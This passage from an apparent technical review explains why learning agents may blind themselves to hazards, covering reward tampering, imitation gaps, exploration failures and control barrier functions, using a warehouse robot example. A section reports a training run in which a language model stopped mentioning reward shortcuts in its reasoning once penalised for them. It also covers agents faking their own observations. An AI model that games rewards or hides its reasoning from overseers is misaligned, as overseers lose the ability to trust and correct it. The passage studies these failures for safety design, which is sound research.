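These worlds suit the method because some observations in them give certainty. In another of them, the agent can learn whether a rock is dangerous by sampling it from an adjacent square. The robot's camera never gives certainty. Even with a clear lens, it misses one person in ten, so someone may be there when it detects no one, and the shield would always stop the robot from driving through. The robot would lose 5 units per crossing whether its lens was clear, covered or blocked. It would never hit anyone, but it would have no reason to keep its view clear.

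Designers could relax the shield by ignoring states with a very low probability, but this would bring back a limit on the robot's belief, and with it the incentive not to see. The guarantee also depends on the model. A shield that only has to avoid forbidden states is still safe if the model includes movements that can't really happen, but it may allow a collision if the model leaves out a way for someone to enter the aisle.

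### Scoring the world instead of the view

The most direct repair is to make the agent's objective depend on the state of the world. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) proposes that an agent should assign utility to the states in its model of the environment. Before choosing an action, the agent uses its present model to predict what will happen and scores the predicted state. The robot's model would predict that the person would still be in the aisle after it blocked the lens, so the robot would expect driving through to cause the same harm as if it could see. Hibbard compares this with his own refusal to take methamphetamine, which would damage his health and relationships whatever he came to value afterwards.

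The agent needs an accurate model. Hibbard replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than the delusion box, like someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. But even small errors in a model of hazards matter. The robot that estimated people were in the aisle in only 1 of 1000 crossings undervalued its camera by a factor of 27, even though its objective counted every collision.

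*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) shows how to use causal influence diagrams to check an objective for such incentives before anyone builds the agent. Arrows in these diagrams show possible effects between variables such as the agent's decisions, observations and reward. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that variable, to the reward. If every path from an observation to the reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the only reason to influence the observation is to make it more informative.

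For the robot, the diagrams distinguish three designs:

- **The reward comes from the camera.** An arrow leads directly from the reading to the reward, so the robot may gain by spoiling the reading.
- **The reward comes from what happens in the aisle.** The reading affects the reward only through what the robot does next, so the robot has no reason to make the reading worse for its own sake.
- **A rule limits the robot's belief.** The reading also determines which actions the rule allows. This path doesn't depend on the robot's choice, so the robot may again gain by spoiling the reading.

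A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible. The second design removes the reward for not seeing, but it doesn't stop the robot from lifting the crate to save time. The robot still has to weigh the time saved against the lost view.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to push diamonds into a goal area and can see only four squares. Its reward is the number of diamonds it sees there. By visiting a certain square, it can add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to the lens. It earns the most by filling all four squares with fakes and then going to the goal area. An agent that needs the same view to find its way has some reason to keep it clear, but that reason disappears if the reward comes from a separate camera.

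The first of two possible repairs lets the reward depend on the whole history of actions and observations. In the diamond example, the reward could go only to an agent that steps up, steps right and then stops. This works in principle if some fixed policy reliably does the task, but designers who knew that policy could program it directly.

The second repair computes the reward from the agent's belief, as Hibbard suggests. The fake diamonds then earn nothing if the agent's belief still tracks the real ones. The reward function must interpret the belief correctly, which may be difficult when the belief is the internal state of a neural network. The observations must also reveal progress on the task at least some of the time. An agent could also change the model that produces its beliefs. Everitt and colleagues show that it has no incentive to do so if it plans as though its current model will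 also choose its later actions, provided that the reward function is fixed and nothing outside the agent responds directly to its model. They leave practical algorithms and tests of these designs to future work.

Designers can also count harm whether or not the agent detects it. This is easy in a simulation, because the simulator tracks the person's position. If the robot's objective subtracts 1000 units for every collision, the robot loses 2.335 units per crossing with a clear lens under the 0.03 rule and 20 with a blocked lens, so it prefers to see.

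In a real warehouse, the designers would need evidence that the robot can't affect, such as footage from a ceiling camera. If they could check only 1 in 50 crossings, chosen at random, they could set a penalty of 50,000 units for each collision they found, and the expected penalty would be the same as if they checked every crossing. But a robot that always drove through with its lens blocked would be penalized only once in 2,500 crossings on average, so it might learn slowly. The method would fail if the robot could tell which crossings they were checking.

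### A penalty on what a model writes

A penalty that depends on detection can also change what an agent reveals to others. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives evidence from a training run in which a language model's reward depended partly on what it wrote in its reasoning. If mentioning a shortcut lowers the reward, the model can avoid the loss by no longer mentioning it. Unlike an agent that covers its camera, the model could perceive as much as before, but the people reading its reasoning lost information.

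Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the report's figures. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%. Solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, while the number of mentioned ones fell by only about 10%.

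In a comparable run where the training signal didn't depend on the reasoning, the rate at which the model mentioned shortcuts stayed about the same throughout training. This suggests that training pressure on the reasoning caused the silence in the other run. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

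## Why training may fail to produce an agent that looks

If the designers correct the objective so that the robot loses 1000 units for every collision, whether or not its camera records it, keeping the crate low is the better policy unless lifting it saves more than 2.665 units. But designers rarely calculate the best policy and program it directly. Most train the robot by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and shifts towards those that received more reward, or have it copy an expert. Both methods can produce a robot that never looks. Most of the experiments that demonstrate this date from 2017 to 2024 and used small networks in simple simulated worlds. They show how training can fail, but are weaker evidence of how often it fails now.

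### Planning as though uncertainty will vanish

In QMDP, a popular shortcut that Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling described in 1995, the agent plans as though it will see the state perfectly from the next step on. It first calculates Q(s, a), the value of each action a in each state s for an agent that always sees the state. It then weights these values by its belief b(s) and chooses the action with the highest Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a).

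In the tiger problem, an agent using QMDP assumes it will know the tiger's location on the next step, whatever it does now. It therefore assigns the same future value to every action and chooses by immediate payoff alone. Listening has a smaller expected loss than opening a door at random, so the agent listens until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other. This is the optimal policy, so anyone who tested QMDP on the tiger problem might wrongly conclude that the agent values information.

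If we add a "wait" action that has no penalty and reveals nothing, the agent chooses it over listening, which loses 1. Waiting leaves its belief at 0.5, so it waits forever. It had been listening only because listening was the harmless action with the smallest penalty.

A robot using QMDP also lifts the crate, however little time that saves. When it reaches the aisle, it still doesn't know whether anyone is there, so it takes the detour and loses 5 units, when it could have lost 2.335. Nobody gets hurt, because the last decision uses the robot's real belief.

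Designers can reduce the error by having the agent plan several steps with realistic observations before it falls back on QMDP, but this takes more computation. With four actions and two possible readings, each extra step multiplies the number of cases by eight, so a robot that chose how to hold the crate 20 steps before the aisle would have more than 10¹⁸ cases to check.

### Learning to look and learning to use what it sees

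A robot that learns by trial and error has to learn two skills that are useless without each other. Let q be the fraction of crossings in which it keeps the crate low, and let r be the fraction of those in which it acts correctly on the detector's reading. In the rest it takes the detour regardless. The gain from a clear view is g = 2.665 units, and the cost c is the time that lifting the crate would have saved, say 1 unit. Compared with always lifting the crate and taking the detour, the robot's average gain is

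J = q(rg − c)

Many learning algorithms change a policy in whichever direction raises J, at a rate set by the slopes:

∂J/∂q = rg − c

∂J/∂r = qg

When q and r are both zero, the first slope is −1 because looking more often would only waste time while the robot doesn't use what it sees. The second slope is 0 because using the readings better would gain nothing while the robot never gets any good ones. The best policy, with q = r = 1, gains 1.665 units per crossing, but no small change from the starting point improves the result.

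Looking has a net benefit once r exceeds c/g, or about 0.375. A robot that starts below this level can still reach it if it looks often enough in the meantime. If it adjusts q and r in proportion to their slopes, the quantity (rg − c)² − (qg)² stays constant, so the robot learns to look only if q + r starts above 0.375. A robot that starts with both at 0.1 stops looking. One that starts with both at 0.2 looks less and less until q is about 0.1, but by then it uses the readings well enough for looking to have a net benefit, and q rises again. Neural networks represent probabilities differently, which changes the threshold, but a network that starts below it still learns to stop looking.

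Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, called this a chicken-and-egg problem and built tasks to demonstrate it. They trained agents on many related problems. In each trial, an agent had one unscored episode to explore, then a scored episode to use what it had learned.

In their hardest task, the agent used images to navigate a simulated 3D room. It had to fetch a key or a block of the right colour, which was named on a sign on the far side of a barrier. The right object earned 1 point, the wrong one lost 1, and fetching nothing earned 0. There were three possible colours, so an agent that guessed without reading the sign would lose a third of a point on average. Every method that trained exploring and fetching together ended up avoiding all the objects and scoring about 0. Avoiding them was the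 best an agent could do without the sign, but it kept the agent from learning how the sign could help.

Their own method, DREAM, breaks the cycle by teaching the agent to use information before it can gather any. Each training problem has an identity number, and the method works as follows:

- A task policy learns to solve each problem from a short code computed from its number. This raises r while q is still zero.
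- A penalty on the amount of information in the code strips out whatever the task policy doesn't need.
- A separate exploration policy earns a reward for each step that makes the code easier to infer from what it has seen, less a small charge per step.

On a new problem the agent has no useful number, so the task policy uses the code inferred from exploration. DREAM was the only method tested whose agents read the sign and fetched the right object. In a cooking task, its agents checked every fridge before they cooked, while agents trained by one joint method checked only sometimes and scored 3.8 times lower.

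In a follow-up, *Simple Embodied Language Learning as a Byproduct of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Suri and colleagues (2023) tested whether agents would learn to read if they didn't have to. The agents had to find the blue room in a simulated office building, and could either read a floor plan, which earned no reward, or search room by room. DREAM's agents learned to read the plan, while agents trained by three other methods checked some of the rooms and often missed the right one. But with only 5 training buildings, DREAM's agents didn't read the plan either, because they could tell the buildings apart by looking into a few rooms. That habit failed in new buildings. A robot trained in a handful of warehouses might likewise learn where people usually kneel and never learn to check whether someone is there.

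Exploring carried no penalty in these experiments because the first episode didn't count. The robot with the crate has no such episode. It has to give up time on the same crossing where the view might help, so the cost c weighs against looking from the start.

### Copying an expert who can see more

Designers often avoid trial and error by having the robot copy an expert. This fails in a different way if the expert could see more than the robot can. The resulting loss is called the imitation gap.

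Suppose an operator steers the robot while watching the aisle through a ceiling camera. The operator doesn't need the robot's camera, so they always carry the crate high, drive through when the aisle is empty, and take the detour in the 2% of crossings when someone is there. They lose 0.1 units per crossing, not counting the time saved. The robot then learns to imitate the operator using only its own covered camera. The operator took the detour in 3.9% of crossings after an alarm and 1.2% after silence, so the robot does the same. It hits someone in about 19 of every 1000 crossings and loses about 19.5 units on average, nearly as much as if it always drove through. More demonstrations would only make it copy these percentages more exactly.

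In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) proved in general that, for each observation, a perfect imitator learns the average of what the expert did in all the states that could have produced it. Their simplest example is a lighthouse world, a row of cells numbered from −N to N with the goal at one end. The agent starts in the middle and can see only i cells away. The expert can see the goal and walks straight to it, left half the time and right half the time. The imitator therefore moves left or right at random until an end comes into view.

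With N = 10 and i = 1, the expert needs 10 steps. An agent with the short view does best by walking to one end and turning back if the goal isn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. The imitator takes 91 because the expert, which never had to search, gave it no example of searching.

Further training by reinforcement learning may not repair the damage. In another task from Weihs and colleagues, one door opens only with a long code and is worth 1 point. The other doors need no code. One of them is worth 2 points, and opening any of the rest loses 2. The expert knows which door is good and opens it. Agents that imitated this expert scored −0.59 because they opened the doors without codes at random. Agents trained only by reinforcement learning never found the code and scored 0. The usual mixtures of the two methods scored no higher than −0.17.

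Weihs and colleagues' remedy, ADVISOR, adds a second network output that predicts the expert's action from what the learner can see. The learner imitates the expert when this prediction is good and relies on rewards when it is poor, because the expert was then probably using information the learner lacks. ADVISOR scored the full 1 point in the door task. But it needs a reward signal, and designers often choose imitation because they don't have a good one.

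A simpler remedy is to give the expert the learner's view. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a maze. An imitator with a short view did not learn to search when its expert could always see the goal, but it quickly learned the best policy when its expert had the same short view. Similarly, an operator who had to steer by the robot's own camera would have a reason to keep the crate low, and the robot could copy that. However, this makes demonstrations slower and harder to give.

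Another approach is to infer the rewards that would explain the expert's demonstrations, and then plan under the learner's own uncertainty. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024) propose this in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, using the example of a fruit-picking robot with no sense of touch. The people it copies can feel whether a fruit is ripe, so they never show it how to turn a doubtful fruit around and inspect the other side. Because the demonstrations contain no examples of looking, they can't be used to infer how heavily to penalize it. The designers have to estimate that penalty, and a bad estimate could make the robot look too much or not at all.

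The evidence from driving is less clear. Grislain and colleagues trained simulated cars to copy recorded human drivers and restricted what some of the cars could see. They compared imitation alone with imitation plus a small penalty for collisions and leaving the road. The table shows the percentage of test scenarios in which cars collided and the percentage in which they left the road.

| View | Left the road, imitation | Left the road, with penalty | Collided, imitation | Collided, with penalty |
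|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything recorded | 7.8 | 6.7 | 22.2 | 21.2 |
| Circle of 6 metres | 5.7 | 4.5 | 23.5 | 22.7 |
| Circle of 4 metres | 7.2 | 4.3 | 24.3 | 24.3 |

With the shortest view, the penalty kept many more cars on the road but hardly changed the number of collisions. It also helped the cars that could see everything that was recorded, so the restricted view can't explain the whole benefit. Cars trained with the penalty braked hard when road lines came into view, whereas human drivers had braked earlier and more gently. The cars had learned to react to a short view, which is different from learning to slow down before the view gets short.

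The same argument could apply to language models that learn from human text. An engineer may confirm in another window that a backup exists and then type the command that deletes the original. The record contains only the deletion, so a model that imitates it learns to delete without checking. But people also write down much of their checking in manuals, incident reports and step-by-step answers, so a model has many examples to copy. Developers usually then train these models by reinforcement learning on tasks where the model has only its own observations, which may teach it some of the checking it didn't learn from text. Experiments on mazes and cars can't show how much of the problem remains, and Weihs and colleagues left language to future work.

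### Hazards that training rarely includes

A robot can learn to look for a hazard only if its training includes the hazard. Suppose someone is in the aisle in only 1 of 10,000 crossings, but a collision means a loss of 100,000 units. A robot that drives through blind then loses 10 units on average, and one that takes the detour loses 5. A robot with a clear lens that drives through when it gets no warning loses 1.25, so the clear view is well worth having.

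Many algorithms update the policy after each batch of crossings. The probability that a batch of 1000 crossings includes nobody in the aisle is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. In such a batch, the average loss per crossing is zero for driving through blind, about 0.25 units for looking, because of false alarms, and 5 units for always taking the detour. About 90% of batches therefore push the robot towards covering its lens and driving through. A batch with one collision pushes very strongly in the other direction, because the average loss is 100 units per crossing.

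Over many batches these pushes average out correctly, as long as nothing weakens the rare large one. Designers often limit the size of rewards or updates to keep learning stable. If they capped the recorded loss from any one crossing at 1000 units, driving blind would seem to lose only 0.1 units on average, less than the 0.26 units lost by a robot that looks. The robot would then learn to drive blind even with unlimited training.

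Rarity also makes the cycle between looking and using the view harder to escape. If the robot keeps the crate low by chance in 1% of crossings, only one crossing in a million will have both a low crate and someone in the aisle. The robot could take a very long time to learn what an alarm means.

In simulation, designers can make the hazard more common. If they put a person in 1 of 10 simulated crossings, a batch contains about 100 examples. However, a robot that treated this rate as real would estimate the probability of a person after silence at about 0.012, and at 100,000 units per collision it would take the detour regardless. It would then have no use for a clear lens, so training on too many hazards can also teach a robot not to look. Designers can correct for this by counting each crossing with a person as 0.001 of a crossing and each empty one as 1.11, which restores the true average.

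Designers can also search for the gaps after training. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) generates unusual scenarios to find where a robot's learned navigation policy takes unsafe actions. Neither approach helps with a hazard that no designer thinks of and no scenario generator produces.

### Overlooking a later impairment

Some algorithms estimate the value of an action as though the agent would act perfectly afterwards, even if the action will prevent that. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a small world to test this. An agent earns 50 points for reaching a gold coin and loses 1 for every step. It can also drink a flask of whisky, which earns 5 points but makes it move at random 90% of the time from then on. The 5 points offset only five extra steps, and a drunk agent usually needs many more.

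The outcome depended on one term in the learning rule. After each step, the agent compares its estimate for the action it took with a target made up of the reward it received and an estimate of what comes next:

- Q-learning uses r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), the value of the best next action.
- Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

Q-learning is called off-policy because it evaluates a policy other than the one the agent follows. Here it evaluated a policy in which the drunk agent walks straight to the gold, so the agent learned to drink. When Leike and colleagues replaced the Q-learning rule with Sarsa in the same system, Rainbow, the estimates accounted for the drunken wandering and the agent learned to avoid the flask. Agents using the Q-learning rule also quickly learned to avoid it if they added up three actual rewards before relying on an estimate.

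Whisky impairs the agent's ability to act, not its view, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a covered camera. Suppose the robot uses Q-learning and bases its estimates on the height of the crate and the detector's reading. When the crate is high, the best next action after either reading is the detour, which loses 5 units. This estimate is correct because the robot can take the detour, so Q-learning gives the robot no special incentive to cover the lens. The error occurs again if designers train the estimates on the full state of a simulator. The best next action then depends on whether someone is in the aisle, which the robot won't know, and the calculation becomes QMDP.

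Switching to an on-policy rule such as Sarsa has drawbacks too. Its value estimates depend on the agent's current behaviour, so old experience is harder to reuse. They also reflect the random actions the agent takes to explore. If the robot sometimes ignores a clear reading while exploring, looking will seem less valuable during training than it would be afterwards.

### Memory, extra signals and rewards for information

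An agent can have memory and still not learn to look. Many designers give an agent a network with memory because it gains little from looking if it forgets what it saw. But the methods that failed to learn to read the sign could all carry information from the first episode to the second.

In *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, Gözel (2026) analysed a case simple enough to solve exactly. The best policy available to the agent did only 10.4% worse than an ideal controller that sees everything, but training produced a far worse policy. The agent couldn't attribute some of the variation in its results to the part of the state it didn't see, so its value estimates were wrong and moved its policy away from the best one. Giving the agent memory of past observations didn't help, but changing how many steps it looked ahead before relying on its own estimates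 did. This is the same setting that kept agents from the whisky. The analysis covers only one case, though experiments with deep networks closely matched its predictions.

Training can also use facts that the agent won't have later, such as a simulator's record of where the person is. DREAM's identity numbers are another example, and they work because the agent has to learn to recover the information for itself. If such facts are used carelessly, the agent can learn to rely on being given them instead. In the cooking task, another method, IMPORT, also had the numbers. Its agents solved the task when given the number and failed without it, and they did worse than agents trained without the numbers.

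A more general remedy is to reward the agent for reducing its uncertainty. In the equation for J, a bonus larger than c makes looking worthwhile even while r is zero, and the designers can withdraw it once the robot has learned to use its readings. The clear camera provides 0.065 bits of information about the aisle and the covered one 0.005, so the bonus has to be about 17 units per bit to outweigh a saving of 1 unit.

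The bonus must apply only to information about the hazard. Suppose a faulty lamp in the warehouse is on or off at random. Each look at the lamp provides one bit, about 15 times as much information as the clear camera provides about the aisle, so a bonus for any information would give the robot 17 units for each look. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues observed a similar failure. In one of their worlds, coloured buses led to places the agent might need to reach and grey buses led nowhere useful. The identity number encoded the routes of both, with 24 arrangements of each, so half of its information was worthless. DREAM learned to ignore the grey buses, but when the researchers removed the penalty that removes useless information, the agent spent its exploration riding the grey buses.

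Act-then-measure methods, which Krale, Simão and Jansen introduced in 2023, are for tasks in which each observation carries a penalty. The agent first chooses an action as if it will know the state on the next step, then decides separately whether a measurement is worth the penalty. This takes much less computation than planning both together, but it doesn't suit the crate example. The robot would lift the crate in the first stage, where the method ignores uncertainty, and the lens would already be covered by the second. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025) studies a closer problem, in which the agent's own actions trigger its observations.

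Designers can also try to predict the danger of each action. According to *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026), most methods for safe reinforcement learning don't model how the near-term hazard of each action varies when the agent can't see everything. The paper's method learns to predict this risk and relies on more pessimistic value estimates for riskier actions. But lifting a crate in an empty loading bay is safe at first and becomes dangerous only later, in the aisle, so a short-range predictor might not count that danger.

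### A benchmark with the lights off

The closest existing tests are in *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), a set of six game worlds built on the engine of the video game Doom. Each world has three levels of difficulty, and the agent sees only a first-person image. In one world, Remedy Rush, the agent earns points by collecting health items and is penalized for each harmful item it picks up. On levels 2 and 3, the lights regularly go out and both kinds of item become invisible. The agent can stand still, rely on its memory, or find night-vision goggles, which stay visible in the dark and let it see from then on. Fetching the goggles is an information-gathering action, but it takes time, and the goggles turn the whole image green.

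The table compares two ways of training the agent. One adjusts the penalty during training to keep the average cost near a budget of 5. The other subtracts every cost from the reward.

| Level | Health items | Harmful items | Goggles | Reward and cost, budget | Reward and cost, subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (always lit) | 30 | 40 | 0 | 38.2 and 4.9 | 28.2 and 6.8 |
| 2 | 20 | 60 | 2 | 32.9 and 5.2 | 0.01 and 0.03 |
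| 3 | 10 | 80 | 1 | 13.5 and 5.1 | 0.01 and 0.02 |

On the darker levels, the agents trained by subtraction collected almost nothing. They resemble the agents that avoided every object because they hadn't read the sign. But the higher levels also have fewer health items and more harmful ones, so darkness may not be the cause. The scores also don't show how often any agent fetched the goggles.

Starting with easier levels helped. Tomilin and colleagues trained one agent on the three levels in turn and another only on level 3, for the same total number of steps. On level 3, the agent trained on all three levels earned a reward of 18.8 and the other earned 6.7, both within the budget. This would fit the argument about q and r, since an agent that has already learned which items are harmful has more use for goggles, but practice on easier levels could also help in other ways.

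In Precipice Plunge, another of the worlds, the agent earns points for descending into a cave that gets darker with depth, and long falls injure it. On level 2, agents that also received the distance to each point in the image earned 34% more reward, so seeing well matters there. But every route down is dark, so the agent can't do the task in a way that preserves its view.

A direct test would let the agent choose between an action that does the task but hides a hazard and a slightly slower one that does the same task without hiding it. A limited search found no such experiment. Researchers could run one with the crate by training one group of robots in a simulator where lifting it covers the lens and another group where it doesn't, with the same time saved and the same people in the aisle. If both groups lifted the crate equally often when the clear view was worth more than the time saved,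 training would have failed to teach the first group what it lost by covering the lens. To find out why, the researchers could make people more common in the aisle, or teach the robots to use a clear reading before letting them choose how to carry the crate.

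## Keeping hazards in view in robots and vehicles

Designers can train a robot to look where it is going, but they can also build this requirement into the software that plans and controls its movements. To build it in, they need a model of how each movement affects what the sensors can detect.

### Active perception

In *Active Perception* (1988), Ruzena Bajcsy noted that people turn their heads, change position and put on glasses to see better, and that research on machine perception had no adequate theory of this. She proposed treating sensing as a control problem, in which what a machine has understood so far determines what it measures next. *Revisiting Active Perception* (2016), by Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos, defines an active perceiver as one that knows why it wants to sense something, and then chooses what to perceive and how, when and where. A robot meets this definition if it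 carries its crate low so that it can see anyone kneeling in the aisle, but not if it does so only because the shelves are low, even though it sees equally well in both cases.

Some recent robots move in order to see. The humanoid in *LoGo* (2026) turns its head to inspect the route ahead. If a pedestrian blocks its view, it looks around for a way past, then looks back at the pedestrian to keep its distance while walking by. *Recovering the View* (2026) uses one robot arm to move a camera and another to do the task. When something blocked the camera's view, the system succeeded in 22 of 30 trials, compared with 13 of 30 for the best alternative. Operators had demonstrated each task 50 times with the view blocked, so the system had examples of how to look, which many systems that learn by imitation lack. In both cases, however, something other than the robot's own action blocked the view.

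A robot can also degrade its own sensing by moving. If a camera with 640 pixels across a 70-degree view turns at 100 degrees per second, each point smears across about 9 pixels in an exposure of a hundredth of a second. A quadrotor drone has to tilt about 22 degrees to accelerate sideways at 4 m/s², and a camera fixed to its frame tilts with it. When the humanoid in *AdaptManip* (2026) carries a box, its body and hands often hide the box from its camera. A truck can raise dust in front of its own sensors, and a drone's rotors can drown out a shout.

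### Driving faster than the sensors allow

Suppose a car travels at speed v and can detect a hazard at a range of R. It covers a distance of vt during its reaction time t, and another v²/(2a) while braking with deceleration a. It can stop in time only if

vt + v²/(2a) ≤ R

A car that reacts in 0.5 s, brakes at 6 m/s² and has a sensor range of 40 m can stop within that range if its speed v, in m/s, satisfies v² + 6v − 480 ≤ 0. The highest safe speed is −3 + √489, or about 19.1 m/s (69 km/h). At that speed, the car travels 9.6 m before it starts to brake and 30.4 m while braking. Doubling the sensor's range would raise the safe speed by only 47%, to 28.1 m/s, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

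Driving too fast can degrade a car's observation of hazards even if its sensor works equally well at every speed, because the car must detect a hazard while it can still brake in time. At 25 m/s, the car needs about 65 m to stop. At the last moment when braking could prevent a collision, the hazard is still almost 25 m beyond the sensor's range, so the car has no information about it. At 19 m/s, the hazard is already within range at that moment.

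Speed may also make the sensor worse, for example by blurring its images. Suppose, for illustration, that the range R shrinks by 1 m for each m/s of speed. Then R = 40 − v, the condition becomes v² + 18v − 480 ≤ 0, and the highest safe speed falls to about 14.7 m/s (53 km/h). If the designers assumed a fixed range and let the car drive at 19.1 m/s, it would detect the hazard only 20.9 m away, begin braking with 11.3 m left, and hit the hazard at about 15 m/s.

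### Control barrier functions

The stopping-distance condition shows whether a speed is safe. A control barrier function turns a condition like this into a limit on each command the robot can carry out. It is a function h of the robot's state that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. The robot may use only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The function may fall quickly while h is large, but has to fall more slowly as h approaches zero. At zero it can't fall at all. A robot that starts in a safe state and always obeys the rule therefore stays safe.

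Suppose a robot can set its speed directly, and h is its distance from a person minus a margin of half a metre. Driving towards the person at speed v reduces h at rate v, so the rule becomes v ≤ αh. If α is 1 per second, the robot may drive at up to 2 m/s when h is 2 m, but only 0.5 m/s when h is 0.5 m. A safety filter passes slower commands unchanged and reduces faster ones to the limit. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that the filter changes the command as little as necessary and works with any controller. When the robot can move in several directions, the filter finds the closest permitted command by solving a small optimisation problem many times per second.

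Real vehicles can't change speed instantly, so h has to account for braking distance. Ignoring reaction time, a suitable choice is h = d − v²/(2a), where d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the vehicle's speed, and a is its maximum braking deceleration. If the vehicle's acceleration is u, then h changes at a rate of −v(1 + u/a). Full braking, with u = −a, makes this rate zero, so the vehicle has at least one permitted command as long as h isn't already negative. When h reaches zero, only full braking is permitted.

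The filter gets d from the robot's sensors, so a person the robot hasn't detected places no limit on its speed. *Embedded Safe Reactive Navigation for Multirotors Systems using Control Barrier Functions* (Misyats, Harms and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an experiment with a small drone that keeps no map and reacts only to what its depth camera currently detects. As the drone flew past some panels, h was smallest on the approach. Once a panel left the camera's view, h became large because the filter no longer included that panel in its calculation, even though the drone was no safer than just before.

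### Barriers that protect the view

Misyats and colleagues point out that a drone like theirs can't be completely safe if its view is narrower than 180 degrees, because it can move towards an obstacle just outside the view. They therefore add two more barrier functions, one for each side of the camera's view. Each measures how far the drone's velocity points inwards from that side, and together they are meant to keep the drone flying only in directions the camera can see.

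The drone avoided collisions when an operator steered it at obstacles in a hallway. It also avoided a panel that someone placed in its path while it followed an ellipse at up to 2.75 m/s. But the filter protects the drone's view only approximately. The calculation ignores the drone's tilt, and Misyats and colleagues left out the upper and lower edges of the view because they would restrict climbing and descending too much. The filter can also exceed the side limits at a penalty. In fast turns, the drone skidded slightly outside them, and the limits made it follow its route less accurately.

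Other barriers keep particular objects in view. *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot with a 50-degree view that had to keep watching four moving objects without knowing how many there were. The robot represented its belief with 3000 particles, each a possible position and velocity of an object. The barrier limited the estimated probability that any object was outside the view. With a limit of 1%, the robot never lost sight of an object in 100 runs, and with a limit of 20% it lost sight of one in 5 runs. A robot that reduced each cluster of particles to its average failed in 49 runs, and one that used only the most likely particle failed in 31. Like the warehouse robot after an alarm, this robot needed to use its whole belief rather than only its best guess.

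*Nested Field-of-View Barriers for Teleoperated Multi-Robot Relay Chains* (2026) applies the same idea to robots that must stay within each other's sight. One barrier covers the full field of view, and a less strict barrier around a smaller field makes follower robots start moving before they reach the edge.

*TANGO-VIO* (Sanlan, Altunkaya and colleagues, 2026) uses a barrier to protect a drone's ability to locate landmarks with its navigation camera. The drone estimates landmarks' positions from how their directions change as it moves, so it can't estimate them well if it hovers or turns on the spot. The barrier sets a minimum for the information in these directions and changes the drone's velocity when the information would fall below it. A strict version always enforces this minimum, while a softer one lets the information fall below it so that the drone can stay closer to its planned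 motion.

None of these barriers can make up for detecting a hazard too late. Han and colleagues leave a margin for surprises by making the robot obey a stricter limit. If the real limit is 5% and the robot works to 1%, the expected number of objects in the danger zone can rise by about 0.04 when new readings arrive before it exceeds the real limit. A person who suddenly comes into view inside the danger zone adds about 1, which is far more than that margin.

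### Watching the edge of known space

*SEAMLiS* (Kim, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) aims to make robots detect unknown obstacles early enough to avoid them. The robots explore a space with obstacles that aren't on their maps. To make progress, they plan routes as though unseen space were empty, and they normally point their sensors where they can see the most new area. Because they can face one way while moving another, they may travel sideways into something they haven't seen.

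SEAMLiS finds the point where a robot's planned route leaves the space it has already seen to be free. It then calculates a visibility margin:

h = d − v²/(2a) − (v/ω)Δθ

Here d is the distance along the route to that point, v is the robot's top speed, a is its maximum deceleration, ω is its fastest turning rate, and Δθ is the angle by which the point lies outside the robot's view. The last term is the distance the robot could travel while turning to look. With the simulation's top speed of 1.5 m/s and deceleration of 2 m/s², braking takes 0.56 m. If the point is 30 degrees outside the view and the robot can turn at 60 degrees per second, turning takes half a second, during which the robot could travel 0.75 m. The margin is then 0.69 m for a point 2 m away, so the robot can keep looking elsewhere, but −0.11 m for a point 1.2 m away, so the robot should already have started turning.

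At each update, the software simulates what would happen if the robot kept exploring for a short time and then turned to face its direction of travel. If the margin never becomes negative in the simulation, the robot may keep exploring. Otherwise, it immediately turns to look ahead. A separate barrier function steers the robot around obstacles it has detected.

Kim and colleagues prove that the robots never collide under these conditions:

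- The obstacles don't move, and the robots share their own positions.
- The sensor correctly identifies everything in view, up to a known error.
- The sensor's range is at least the braking distance plus a safety radius.
- Each robot starts with a margin of zero or more.
- The filter that steers around obstacles always has a permitted command.

The last condition is strong because several obstacles together could leave a robot with no permitted command, even if it could avoid each one alone.

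In the simulations, robots had to map 98% of a 24-by-18-metre space within a time limit. The table shows the results for one of two methods of assigning goals, as percentages of 100 trials. Trials that ran out of time count as neither finished nor collided.

| Where the sensor points | Finished, 1 robot | Collided, 1 robot | Finished, 2 robots | Collided, 2 robots | Finished, 3 robots | Collided, 3 robots |
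|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns at a constant rate | 36 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Towards the most new area | 100 | 0 | 53 | 47 | 0 | 100 |
| Direction of travel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SEAMLiS | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

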